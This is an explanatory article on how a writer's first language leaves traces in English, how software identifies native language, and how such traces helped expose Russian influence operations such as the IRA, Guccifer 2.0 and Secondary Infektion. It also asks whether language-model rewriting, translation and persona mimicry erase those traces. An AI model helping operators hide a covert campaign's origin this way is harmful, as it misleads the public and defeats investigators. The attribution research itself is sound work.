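# Do language models erase the linguistic tells that exposed foreign influence operators?

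## How a first language shows in a second, and what that can prove

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Many run social media accounts in the names of invented people, such as a retired American soldier, and operators in another country write the posts. Operators often write in a language they learned at school or later, and in the 2010s their mistakes helped investigators link covert accounts to people abroad. Since the end of 2022, anyone has been able to use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to correct such mistakes within seconds.

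*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by a NATO centre and a Ukrainian one, uses a wider definition that covers any coordinated set of activities that aims to change an audience's perceptions or behaviour to the influencer's benefit. An open advertising campaign would fit that definition, but investigators have something to expose only when an operation is hidden.

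Linguists call the language a person grew up with the first language, or L1, and any language learned later a second language, or L2, even if it is the person's third or fourth. Cross-linguistic influence is the effect of the L1 on grammar, word choice and argument in the L2. Uluslu and Murphy (2026), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production*, start from Jarvis and Pavlenko's broader definition, under which any language a person knows can influence any other. On their account, both of a bilingual speaker's languages are active while the speaker builds a sentence. Words and structures from both compete, and sometimes the competition is not fully settled before the speaker produces the sentence. That would explain why people who know a rule of English still break it. It would also explain why, according to Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) in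 *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, even highly proficient speakers keep traces of their L1 without noticing.

### Where the traces appear

A first language shows most visibly in spelling. For *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus*, Acharya, Liebl and colleagues (2025) collected essays by international master's students at an American university and had the language model GPT-4o label the errors. One Arabic speaker wrote "attande" for "attend". The model attributed this mostly to Arabic, which has different vowels and usually leaves short ones unwritten. It also gave a weight of 0.3 to ordinary spelling by ear, which is fair, since a native English speaker who spells poorly might make the same mistake. Punctuation carries over too. German and Russian both require a comma before a clause that begins with "that",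 and writers from those languages often put one there in English.

The best-known grammatical trace of a first language is a missing or misplaced article. Russian has no "a" or "the". *#TrollTracker*, a 2018 guide from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes a Russian-run account that posed as American and warned that the country would "burn in flames of a shame". Russian questions also keep the word order of statements, which is why another such account wrote "Why our government doesn't send us some help?!"

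A first language can leave traces in a second without causing mistakes. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) counted features in the abstracts of published research papers, which reviewers had read and authors had presumably polished. In papers from 2015 and earlier, Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors used fewer articles ("a", "an" and "the") than the others, while French and German authors used more subordinate clauses. These differences are in how often writers use a construction, so they can appear even when every sentence is correct, but it takes a fair amount of text to see them.

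Writers choose the wrong word where two languages divide up meanings differently. A Vietnamese student in Acharya and colleagues' collection wrote "experiment" for "experience", because one Vietnamese word can cover both. A Chinese student wrote "in the learning aspect", a literal rendering of a common Chinese phrase. False friends, words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, also cause errors. Fobbe (2014), in *Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the Russian word for a theatre performance, *spektakl*, whose German lookalike *Spektakel* mainly means a noisy disturbance.

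Ways of arguing are harder to trace to a first language. Uluslu and colleagues describe an essay by a Hindi speaker who keeps opening sentences with "As we know", which presents the point that follows as shared knowledge. They cautiously link the habit to templates taught in some South Asian schools. Utami and Sasano call such preferences rhetorical transfer and expect to find them in fluent writing that no longer has grammatical errors.

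The last kind of clue is cultural knowledge. A self-described Texan who gives the temperature in Celsius may give himself away without making any mistake in English. Such clues point to a place rather than a language. Investigators have no reason to exclude them, but researchers who want to study language alone try to remove them. Uluslu and colleagues, for example, masked the names of people, places and nationalities before they asked a model to guess each writer's L1.

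### Four questions that run together

Traces like these can bear on whether the writer is a non-native speaker, what the writer's first language is, who the writer is, and who runs the operation. Even specialists confuse these questions. After the 2014 break-in at Sony Pictures, the security company Taia Global studied the hackers' English and announced that native language identification, which means inferring a writer's first language from text in a second, had established their nationality. The method could not establish that, because people of different nationalities can share a first language. Commenting on *Stylometric analysis of the Sony Hacking*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, the company's chief scientist, Shlomo Argamon, apologised for the announcement's overly definite title.

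Even telling whether a writer is non-native is difficult, because errors can have other causes. Fobbe treats "irregardless" and misspelt foreign words as signs of little schooling. "As we know" may belong to Indian English, which some people speak from childhood. Some writers also fake non-native errors, usually badly. The linguist Karin Pittner explains in Ruhr University Bochum's *Forensic linguistics* that they put every verb in the infinitive, as they would when talking to a foreigner, but get much harder constructions right.

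Argamon saw a mismatch of this sort in the messages of the Shadow Brokers, who in August 2016 offered stolen US National Security Agency hacking tools for sale. In Taia Global's *Initial Linguistic Analysis of the Shadowbrokers Texts* (2016), he listed seven kinds of non-native error, such as missing articles, and found that the author made none of them consistently. The spelling was perfect, including "dictatorship" and "consolation", and some errors were in idioms that a weak speaker of English would be unlikely to know. He concluded that the author was most likely a native speaker of American English who inserted the errors deliberately. That would make the messages a false flag, a text with planted traces that make it look like someone else's work. But Argamon's analysis was qualitative and assumed a single author, and several authors of unequal skill would also produce inconsistent errors.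 Even if the analysis was right, as the technology site Motherboard observed, it did not identify the hackers.

Working out a non-native writer's first language (L1) is a branch of author profiling, which infers traits such as age, region or L1 from text. Few traces belong to only one language. DFRLab notes that Polish and Latvian speakers have the same trouble with "the" as Russians, and the article counts above would add Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. A trace of Russian can also come from someone who isn't a native speaker. Readers of the Language Log post asked whether a North Korean who had learned Russian before English might make Russian mistakes in English. Argamon thought it unlikely that a second language would outweigh the first, but another reader replied that research on third languages, though limited, sometimes finds that it does. A linguist whom the blog consulted said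 the analysis also relied on all the authors sharing one L1, none having planted errors, and no translation software having produced the mistakes. Argamon answered that his team had considered Google Translate, but its errors did not seem similar to the hackers', and that planted errors were unlikely to fit one language so consistently. He said the team was still looking for ways to test whether the authors shared an L1.

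Correctly identifying a writer's first language does not identify their country. Russian is the first language of millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel, and Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries. Inferring the language from the country is no safer. Utami and Sasano had to guess the first language of the authors they studied from names and employers, and they concede that this fails for a researcher with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States.

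Identifying an individual writer is called authorship attribution and, unlike profiling, it requires other texts by a suspect for comparison. A first language only narrows the field to some millions of people. Fobbe rejects the popular idea of a "linguistic fingerprint" because a person's writing changes over the years, contains no feature unique to that person, and overlaps with other people's. Her example is the Unabomber, who sent mail bombs in the United States into the 1990s and got a long manifesto published. One reader noticed the phrase "coolheaded logician" in it and thought of his brother. Plenty of people might use that phrase, so it could not identify the writer, but it was enough to start a search of the brother's house, where police found a text with many of the same expressions.

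Operational attribution means identifying the country, organisation or company responsible for an operation. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. Language evidence concerns the person at the keys. A specialist consulted by Language Log said that finding Russian traces in a piece of code "doesn't tell you anything about who is paying the programmers' salaries". An emigrant who posts angrily about American politics in Russian-flavoured English may be working for nobody. A government can also hire local writers in the country it wants to influence, and their posts will have no foreign traces.

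The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world and demanded ransom, shows that identifying a writer's language may not reveal who was responsible. The security company Flashpoint compared the ransom notes, which came in 28 languages. According to Language Log's *Attribution of the WannaCry ransomware to Chinese speakers*, Flashpoint judged that nearly all had been produced with Google Translate, and that a person had probably written only the English note and the two Chinese ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* later named a North Korean hacking team as responsible for both WannaCry and the Sony attack. The two findings are compatible, since the writer could have been a Chinese speaker working for North Korea or a North Korean who wrote good Chinese.

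Professional investigators therefore give language modest weight. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) sorts evidence into technical (domain names, internet addresses), behavioural (when and how accounts post) and contextual (linguistic markers, political circumstances, who benefits). The company's analysts then state a conclusion with low, moderate or high confidence, partly because states have run false-flag campaigns. Smith and colleagues also grade attributions by how specific they are, from only placing the actors in a certain country to naming the individuals, their organisation and the government they act for. Establishing legal responsibility is a further step, which is hard when a state has outsourced the work, as Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) argues.

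Language evidence is more useful here for contradicting a cover story than for identifying an operator. Leaving out "a" and "the" is unremarkable in someone who says they are an immigrant, but it needs explaining when an account claims an Ohio childhood and does it for two years. DFRLab advises investigators to look further at such accounts. The errors do not prove who the operator is, but they are a reason to start checking, and anyone can see them without access to a platform's internal records.

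### What a language model does to the text

A language model has learned from an enormous quantity of writing which words tend to follow which. When a user asks it to improve a draft, it rewrites the passage word by word, and each choice depends on the draft, the instruction and what was common in its training text. Odd phrases tend to be replaced by ordinary ones, so the model can remove Hindi or Russian habits without looking for them. Utami and Sasano argue that because so much of the training text is American, the revision pulls a foreign writer's English towards American norms in particular.

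How much changes depends on the strength of the rewriting. A minimal edit fixes errors and leaves everything else alone. A fluency edit also smooths the phrasing, and a paraphrase rewords the whole text. Uluslu and colleagues put a Hindi speaker's sentence about learning English through each of them:

| Version | From the first half | From the second half |
|---|---|---|
| As written | "searches the way how to learn english" | "most of learners searches online method" |
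| Minimal edit | "searches for the way to learn English" | "most learners search for an online method" |
| Fluency edit | "searches for ways to learn English" | "most learners look for online methods" |
| Paraphrase | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | "most turn to online methods" |

After the minimal edit every word is acceptable English, yet "the way to learn English" is still slightly off, possibly because of a Hindi construction that pairs two clauses. The fluency edit removes it, although the user had asked the model only to improve the grammar and fix the errors, so someone who wants only correction may get a good deal more. For the paraphrase, the model was told to make the text sound natural and fluent, and it even changed what was being learned from English to "skills". Elsewhere in the same essay, two of the sentences that the researchers print begin with "As we know". Both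 instances of the phrase remain after the fluency edit, and one remains after the paraphrase.

Instead of drafting in the second language, an operator can have a model translate from the first or write a post from a short instruction, so there are no learner's errors to correct. The operator can also ask for text that sounds as if a member of a particular group wrote it, such as a nurse from Texas. This cultural mimicry request is aimed at the cultural layer, which grammar correction doesn't change. When operators work this way, does enough of the first language survive for an investigator to notice, and if not, what other evidence can expose them?

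## How software learned to identify a writer's native language, 2005 to 2018

An investigator reading a suspicious post may notice a missing article or an odd phrase, but a program can count hundreds of small habits, most of them too slight for a reader to notice, and compare the counts with those of writers whose first language the researchers know. Koppel, Schler and Zigdon (2005), in *Determining an Author's Native Language by Mining a Text for Errors*, set the pattern for most later work. They used the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE), a collection of essays by university students from many countries, and took 258 essays each from Russia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France and Spain. The essays were roughly 500 to 850 words long.

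The program computed about a thousand numbers for each essay. Four hundred were frequencies of function words, such as "the", "of" and "if", which carry grammar rather than subject matter. Another 200 were for short letter sequences, and 250 were for pairs of word classes that rarely appear next to each other in standard English. The last 185 were for types of error, such as repeated, missing and swapped letters. After training, the program identified the writer's first language correctly in about 80% of the essays it had not seen, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

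Koppel later described the most useful clues in a talk at a 2007 NATO meeting, which Koppel, Schler and Messeri published as *Authorship Attribution in Law Enforcement Scenarios*. Spanish speakers wrote "cuality", "confortable" and "comit". Czech speakers doubled consonants that should be single, as in "remmit", and French speakers put an "o" where English has another vowel, as in "outhor". Other clues were correct words used unusually often, such as "indeed" by French speakers and "over" by Russian speakers.

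Software still relied heavily on writers' mistakes. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (2009), Argamon (who later studied the Sony and Shadow Brokers messages), Koppel and colleagues tested software on the same five groups of students. It got 65.1% right from function words and parts of speech alone, and more than 80% when errors and other oddities were added. So roughly a fifth of the correct answers depended on the kind of slip that a spelling checker often fixes.

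### From counts to a guess

Take an invented sentence, "She explained me the problem", which speakers of several languages might write for "She explained the problem to me". A program can count various things in it:

| Feature | What the program counts | Examples from the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | Articles, pronouns, prepositions and the like | "she", "me", "the" |
| Character sequences | Runs of letters and spaces | "expl", "d me", "e th" |
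| Part-of-speech sequences | Runs of word classes | verb + pronoun, pronoun + article |
| Dependency relations | Which word depends on which, and how | "me" as an object of "explained" |
| Error types | Mistakes that a checker recognises | missing "to" |

Researchers call the runs n-grams, where *n* is the number of characters, words or word classes in a run. Character n-grams pick up misspellings, word endings and the joins between words without any analysis of grammar. In 2007 Tsur and Rappoport reached 66% accuracy using only pairs of characters, according to Wong and Dras in *Contrastive Analysis and Native Language Identification* (2009). Tsur and Rappoport suggested that people prefer English words that sound like their own language.

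Raw counts are higher in longer essays, so the program usually divides each count by the length of the text. Many systems then give less weight to features that appear in many texts. One common scheme, tf-idf, divides the total number of texts by the number that contain the feature, then multiplies the feature's count by the logarithm of the result. Another, log-entropy, takes the logarithm of the count and multiplies it by a factor that ranges from zero for a feature spread evenly over all the texts to one for a feature found in a single text.

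The text is now a list of numbers, $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Training produces a list of weights for each candidate language $j$, $W^j = (w_1^j, \dots, w_n^j)$. The program multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the language with the highest total:

$$\text{chosen language} = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^j x_i$$

Argamon and colleagues say that the most effective classifiers for authorship problems all had this form. They differ in how the weights are set. A support vector machine, the most popular method in these years, uses the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the groups of training texts. Logistic regression uses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. Conveniently, the difference between two languages' totals is then the logarithm of the odds between them. Koppel told the NATO meeting that the choice of method hardly matters,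 because the good ones all give about the same results, and that effort is better spent on the features.

Here is an example with invented weights, two features and two languages:

| | Missing articles per 1,000 words | Single consonants for double ("comit") per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for Russian | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Weight for Spanish | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Suppose a 500-word essay has six missing articles and one "comit", or 12 and 2 per 1,000 words. The total for Russian is 0.25 × 12 + 0.10 × 2 = 3.2, and for Spanish it is 0.05 × 12 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.8. The difference is 1.4, and $e^{1.4}$ is about 4, so the odds are four to one for Russian. With three more misspellings like "comit", the second rate rises to 8. The totals become 3.8 and 5.4, and the odds are now about five to one for Spanish. If somebody corrects every error, both totals fall to zero and the odds are even. The classifier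 would also label a Polish speaker who left out six articles as Russian, since its only other label is Spanish.

Real features separate languages much less sharply. Wong and Dras ran a grammar checker over 70 essays from each of seven native-language groups and counted misused articles and other determiners. The averages were 82 per 1,000 words for Czech speakers, 72 for Russian, 71 for Spanish and 69 for French. The differences across the seven groups were statistically significant, but Russian and Spanish speakers had almost the same rate, and nearly half of the errors the checker flagged in a sample were false alarms. When Wong and Dras trained a classifier on this and two other kinds of grammatical error, it classified 43 of 175 test essays correctly, about 25%, compared with 14% expected by chance. A classifier needs hundreds or thousands of such weak clues to be useful.

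Classifiers that use different features tend to fail on different texts, so many researchers combine several. The simplest way is to let them vote. In stacking, a further classifier takes the others' outputs and learns how much weight to give each. A classifier can be tested fairly only on writers who were not in its training data. With a small collection, researchers often use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the texts into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

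### The problem of topic and the TOEFL11 corpus

Even a test on unseen writers can mislead if each country's students wrote about different topics. Argamon and colleagues also tried content words on the five-language task and reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% using style. The words that identified the Spanish group included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", which seem to come from a literature course, and those for the Russians included "moscow" and "crime". The students had written on assigned topics, and Argamon and colleagues concluded that the differences in content probably resulted from how the essays were collected.

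The same thing can happen with texts written outside language classes. Wong and Dras describe a 2008 study by van Halteren, who identified the original language of translated European Parliament speeches with 87% to 97% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of the source language that survived translation, but many of the best markers were tied to the setting, such as a greeting to the Parliament that translators from German always rendered in the same way.

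The problem was serious enough in ICLE that Brooke and Hirst (2012) questioned whether cross-validation on it was valid at all. A classifier that has learned which country's students wrote about which subject will do well on more essays from the same courses and may do badly anywhere else. ICLE's files also encoded characters differently depending on the writer's first language, according to *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013). A classifier can use that difference to identify the language, but no investigator will find it in a real post.

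*TOEFL11* describes the replacement, a collection of 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007 by people taking the TOEFL, an English exam for university admission. It has 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish. The essays average 348 words, and each answers one of eight questions. Blanchard and colleagues spread the questions as evenly as they could across the languages, but the spread is not quite even. One question has 12 essays by Italian speakers and 157 by Spanish speakers.

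The collection of essays on which researchers tested their programs for years covers the 11 native languages for which at least 1,100 usable essays were available. Persian and Russian are not among them, so researchers could not use the collection to train a program to recognise native speakers of Russian, the language that investigators of influence operations would soon most want to detect. The collection also has no essays by native English speakers, so a classifier trained on it will assign one of the 11 languages to them as well.

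### The competitions of 2013 and 2017

Once researchers had a common collection, they could compare their systems in shared tasks, competitions in which every team gets the same training texts and then has a few days to label a new set. *A Report on the First Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill, 2013) describes a contest with 29 teams. The main task had 1,100 test essays, 100 for each of 11 native languages, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

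Jarvis and colleagues won with 83.6%. They used a single support vector machine with n-grams of words, parts of speech and lemmas (the dictionary forms of words), with log-entropy weighting. A Romanian team came third with 82.7% using only characters. Only three teams had features for spelling errors, which Koppel, Schler and Zigdon had relied on heavily. Errors could still have helped the other systems, because a character n-gram from "outhor" includes the misspelling even if nobody has labelled it. This makes it hard to tell from the scores which clues to a writer's native language would remain after the errors were corrected.

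Some teams also entered a contest in which they could train on anything except TOEFL11, and the best of them scored 56.5%. Tetreault and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the main contest, because most of these teams had less training data and some of it was unsuitable. For Hindi and Telugu, the best team used news articles, tweets from the relevant regions and blogs run through Google Translate, and it did very badly on both languages. But an investigator who had to collect training texts from the web would have faced much the same problems.

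The systems had improved by 2017. In *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task*, Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues (2017) write that the winning team, ItaliaNLP Lab, correctly labelled 88.2% of a new set of essays. The team used stacking, in which one classifier guessed the writer's native language from each sentence and a second used those guesses, along with the usual features, to label the whole essay. The extra layer helped only a little. Seven teams were statistically tied for first place, and one of them used a single support vector machine on word pairs and seven-character sequences. Neural networks, which include today's language models, did no better than these older methods.

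In a 2018 journal article on stacking and other ways of combining classifiers, Malmasi and Dras reached 87.1% accuracy on the 2013 test essays. The best system in the original competition had reached 83.6%, so five years of work had removed about a fifth of the errors. Nobody in either competition measured how well people would do at the task. The organisers of the first one suggested testing experienced language teachers, and expected the computers to do better.

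### Guessing age, gender and personality

The same procedure works for other traits if the training texts are labeled with them. This matters for covert accounts because an invented person has an age and a gender as well as a home town. Argamon and colleagues collected the posts of 19,320 bloggers who had given their age and gender. Their classifier got gender right for 76.1% of the bloggers and chose correctly among three age groups for 77.7%. Women used more personal pronouns, and men used more articles and more words about technology. Teenagers left the apostrophe out of "dont" and wrote about school.

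They also tried to detect neuroticism, roughly the tendency to worry, in 198 essays by psychology students who had taken a personality test. Using style alone, the program classified 65.7% of the essays correctly, where chance was 50%. Close friends who guess at each other's neuroticism average 69%, according to a study they cite, but the program had an easier task because the researchers had dropped everyone in the middle third of the scale.

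These results are modest, given that the bloggers had written an average of 7,250 words each. The program got about one in four genders wrong. Much of what it used was also within a writer's control. An operator posing as a teenager can write "lol" and leave out apostrophes. In 2013, a series of shared tasks called PAN added profiling and required teams to predict age group and gender together. The results page, PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), lists a baseline of 0.165, close to what random guessing gives with two genders and three age groups. Two teams scored below that baseline.

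### Short posts, good writers and unfamiliar kinds of text

Length matters because rates are unstable in short texts. In the invented example above, a 50-word post with one missing article has a rate of 20 per 1,000 words, which alone would put the odds at about 55 to one for Russian, though anyone might make that slip while typing on a phone. Some real evidence comes from the 2017 competition, where a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.71 on essays averaging 316 words and 0.54 on transcripts of 45-second spoken answers averaging about 90 words. (The score, F1, combines how many of a language's texts the system finds with how many of its guesses for that language are right.) Speech differs from writing in other ways too, and Malmasi and colleagues proposed joining transcripts together to test whether length caused the lower score.

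Koppel and colleagues measured how text length affected a program's ability to identify individual writers among 10,000 bloggers. The program could decline to answer when no candidate stood out. When it was set to identify 30% of all the texts correctly, 90% of the answers it gave were right for texts of 500 to 600 words, and 82% for texts of 200 words. Tweets are even shorter, and an investigator can join an account's posts into one long text only by assuming that one person wrote them all. Declining to answer would also have suited native language identification, but the competitions required a guess for every essay.

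In the 2013 results, good English evidently did not hide a writer's first language by itself, even though skilled writers make fewer mistakes. In TOEFL11 as a whole, 673 of the 1,100 German speakers' essays had high marks, against 188 of the Japanese speakers'. Yet the winning system did better on German (0.893) than on Japanese (0.854). It did worst on Hindi (0.775), whose speakers had marks nearly as good as the Germans'. Proficiency may even have been a clue, because a classifier can learn that a weak essay is more likely to be Japanese than German. Blanchard and colleagues knew this and left the imbalance in because they considered proficiency a real difference between the groups. A classifier relying on that clue would misjudge an operator who writes much better or worse than most speakers of the same first language. Editing is a separate issue from skill, and Koppel told the NATO meeting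 that a writer's oddities are the best evidence in unedited text such as email but useless in edited documents.

Accuracy fell most when the kind of text changed. In *Native Language Identification Across Text Types* (2015), Stehwien and Padó trained a classifier on TOEFL11 essays by writers who each had one of seven first languages, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. The classifier was right on 94% of other TOEFL11 essays. They also tested it on ICLE, posts from Lang-8 (a website where learners ask native speakers for corrections), and research papers in computational linguistics.

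| Test texts | Average length in words | Accuracy after training on TOEFL11 | Accuracy after training on the same kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLE essays | 612 | 79.5% | 96.1% |
| Lang-8 posts | 731 | 57.7% | 77.1% |
| Research papers | 3,850 | 49.5% | 85.7% |

The Lang-8 posts are the closest of the three to social media. On them, the classifier trained on exam essays was wrong more than 40% of the time, even with only seven languages to choose from and far more text than a typical post provides. Many of the features behind the 85.7% for research papers reflected the research topics that different countries prefer, so that figure may overstate how well software can identify a native language from polished writing. Stehwien and Padó had also inferred the papers' authors' first languages mostly from the countries in their email addresses, although a check of a small sample found these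 inferences correct more than 95% of the time.

They recovered most of the lost accuracy by damaging the data and training a model to restore it, which favours patterns common to both kinds of text. Accuracy on Lang-8 rose to 90%. However, the classifier still trained on Lang-8 posts with known first languages, so the technique did not help anyone who lacked such texts. Investigators of influence operations had few comparable texts until 2018, when large collections of posts by exposed troll accounts became public and researchers began to train classifiers on them.

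## Influence operations in which language errors were evidence, 2014 to 2020

The best-known troll accounts whose posts became public in 2018 belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg that paid people to post political comments under invented names. Much of the accounts' English was poor, but the mistakes didn't expose the company, because Russian reporters had found it by September 2013, before it set up the department that wrote for Americans.

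### The Internet Research Agency

*How They Did It*, by Ben Nimmo and Aric Toler for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how reporters exposed a company that hired people to write online comments. Natalya Lvova answered its advertisement for an "internet operator" and then described on a Russian social network a team whose members each had to write about 100 comments a day. Two reporters applied for jobs at the company and wrote about it under their own names. In February 2015 one of them, Andrei Soshnikov, published photographs, videos and written assignments from an unnamed insider. He also traced the company's ownership to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large government contracts. The assignments already included American subjects such as mass shootings and police violence.

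Few Americans paid attention to the Internet Research Agency until January 2017, when US intelligence agencies named it. That September, Facebook and Twitter said they had removed several hundred accounts linked to it, but did not identify them. The Russian outlet RBC published a leaked list of the most effective accounts in October, and Democrats in Congress published a list of 2,752 that Twitter had given them.

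The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes the operation's money, staff and travel. By mid-2016 more than eighty employees worked on the American operation, which the company at times called the "translator project". Prigozhin's firm paid for it through about fourteen bank accounts and labelled the payments as software support. In May 2016, a few days before Prigozhin turned 55, the operators arranged for a real American to stand in front of the White House with a sign that read "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss".

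The IRA tried to get American cultural details right. Its managers matched shifts to American time zones and handed out lists of US holidays, and two employees toured at least nine states in June 2014 to gather material. It had less success with grammar. NBC News recovered more than 200,000 posts by confirmed Russian accounts, and Nimmo searched them for mistakes typical of Russian speakers. One account wrote "We need fight the terrorism", and another left out the "a" before "#GOP president to stop it". In a video the operators used in a 2014 hoax about a chemical leak, an unseen man yells at a television, "Now I wonder, what do you watching, guys?"

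These examples fit Russian well, but Nimmo picked them from accounts he already knew to be Russian, and he doesn't report how common such errors were. Anyone could find a few dozen odd sentences in 200,000 posts, so we can't use his examples to estimate how many of the accounts a careful reader could have spotted beforehand.

### Nimmo's criteria and RT's objection

Nimmo, then a senior fellow at DFRLab, published the examples on 29 March 2018 in its guide to spotting Russian trolls. He worried that people were calling each other Russian trolls on flimsy evidence. He first says extreme partisanship is not enough to identify a troll, since plenty of real Americans are that partisan. He then describes the mistakes Russian speakers typically make when using articles and forming questions in English.

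Nimmo then checks the account's politics. He lists events on which the Russian government pushed a distinctive story, from the annexation of Crimea in 2014 to the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, and explains how to search for an account's posts about each one. If an account repeats the Russian story on most of them, he considers it pro-Kremlin. If it also makes the typical mistakes and poses as American or British, it "may be a Russian-operated troll".

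Nimmo calls these clues "indicative, rather than conclusive". The mistakes are well known enough to fake, and since October 2016 some Western users had claimed to be Russian, apparently to provoke opponents and discredit researchers. He therefore advises more caution with recent posts than with older ones. He also concedes that some accounts that post on every listed subject may be genuine, and that some known trolls rarely posted about those subjects.

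Nimmo's own worked example does not cite any mistakes in English as evidence. The account @IamJohnSmith, supposedly run by a Londoner, had attacked a British member of parliament who tweeted about Russian election interference. Nimmo concluded that a Russian troll probably ran the account because it was anonymous, had posted about 37 times a day since March 2017, repeated several Kremlin themes, shared articles from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, and interacted with two confirmed troll accounts.

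RT covered Nimmo's guide to Russian trolls under the headline "Grammar mistakes mean you're a paid Kremlin troll, says Atlantic Council fellow". Its article told Russian immigrants not to bother tweeting "unless your English is flawless", and cited the journalist Yasha Levine, who had called the guide "anti-immigrant crap". Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, replied in *RT Distorts Disinformation Detective's Guide to Russian Trolls* that the guide's part on language is short and that Nimmo himself calls linguistic clues generally insufficient. None of the accounts he identified as trolls was presented as a Russian immigrant's. Most were presented as those of people born in the United States or Britain, and many posted anti-immigrant messages.

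VOA is right about what Nimmo wrote, but part of the objection still holds. Nimmo's suspect is an account that "claims to be a patriotic citizen of another country". A Russian-born American can truthfully claim that without giving a birthplace on Twitter, and may also leave out "a" and "the" and agree with Moscow about Crimea and Syria. Such a person would meet the main criteria honestly, and might escape suspicion only by posting less often or having no contact with confirmed trolls. Nimmo reports no test of the method on posts by ordinary Russian speakers, which he would have needed to learn how many innocent people it would wrongly flag.

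### Guccifer 2.0 and the "Cyber Caliphate"

A cover story is easier to test when it includes a native language. In June 2016, after a security company accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee (DNC), someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone. He said he was Romanian, so a reporter asked him questions in Romanian. According to Motherboard's *Why Does DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Talk Like This*, several Romanians who read the transcript thought he was not a native speaker. Some of his sentences were oddly built, and he used accented letters that Romanians usually skip in a chat. He said the Russian traces he had left in the leaked files were his watermark, but he used the word "filigran", which they found an unusual choice. He soon refused to answer longer questions, and replied "Man, I'm not a pupil at school" in English when the reporter pressed him.

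Specialists disagreed about what his English showed. A teacher of Russian at Columbia University thought the missing "you" in "I've already told!" could indicate a Russian or other Slavic speaker. A professor of Slavic syntax noted that he sometimes left out articles, which she would not necessarily expect from a Romanian, because Romanian has articles. M. J. Connolly, a professor of Slavic linguistics at Boston College, saw "no smoking gun". He would have expected a Russian to use fewer articles and to confuse present and past tenses, and he suggested that the writer could be Moldovan. The chat was good evidence against the writer's claim to be Romanian, but much weaker evidence that he was Russian.

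The leaked files contained further clues. Snopes' *Guccifer 2.0 Claims Responsibility for DNC Hack* (2016) relays a report that one of them was last saved under the name "Felix Edmundovich", written in Cyrillic. Those are the first two names of the founder of the Soviet secret police, so the name may have been a joke or a plant. Dark Reading's *Lone Hacker Taking Credit For DNC Breach Is Likely Russian, Says Researcher* mentions an error message in Russian and the smiley ")))", which is common in Russia and Eastern Europe. The researcher behind these findings, who goes by PwnAllTheThings, still thought a state was probably not responsible. The security company ThreatConnect examined the hacker's story instead of his language. It told The Daily Beast, in *DNC Hacker Unmasked*, that he claimed to have broken in during the summer of 2015 through a software flaw that did not exist until that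 December.

In July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, the officers used a server in Moscow on 15 June 2016 to search for English words and phrases that later appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first blog post. Someone was apparently checking their English before publishing. The searches are also evidence about language, and far more specific than a missing "a" or "the", but nobody could have discovered them by reading the blog. Prosecutors also traced bitcoin payments for the servers and websites that the officers used.

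There is less linguistic evidence about the "Cyber Caliphate", whose name suggested Islamist hackers. In *What Translation Troubles Can Tell Us About Russian Information Warfare*, RAND Corporation analyst Cheravitch (2019) lists its "flawed Arabic" and Guccifer 2.0's Romanian as blunders by Russian operators. Cheravitch quotes no example of the Arabic and doesn't claim that it helped anyone trace the group. Bad Arabic would also be weaker evidence than bad Romanian, because many Islamists aren't native Arabic speakers, and it wouldn't point to Russian in particular.

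Cheravitch mainly asks why a military with skilled hackers wrote so badly. He suspects that superiors heard only flattering reports about the operations, and that operators trusted translation software too much. Sometime after the 2008 war with Georgia, the Russian military's school for psychological warfare began teaching "machine translation" of foreign texts. Recruitment was also difficult. One psychological warfare unit advertised a job that required English but paid well below the average for its region, and a programmer with "intermediate" English left military intelligence after a year. Cheravitch expected Americans to see the same awkward grammar in 2020.

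### Secondary Infektion

On 6 May 2019 Facebook took down 16 accounts, four pages and one Instagram account that it had traced to Russia, having given DFRLab the names shortly before. In *Operation "Secondary Infektion"*, Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues describe how those names led them to a much larger operation that planted false stories on more than 30 social networks and blogging sites. Its operators posted articles in at least six languages and referred to documents, probably forged, in three more. One story claimed that opponents of Brexit were planning to assassinate Boris Johnson.

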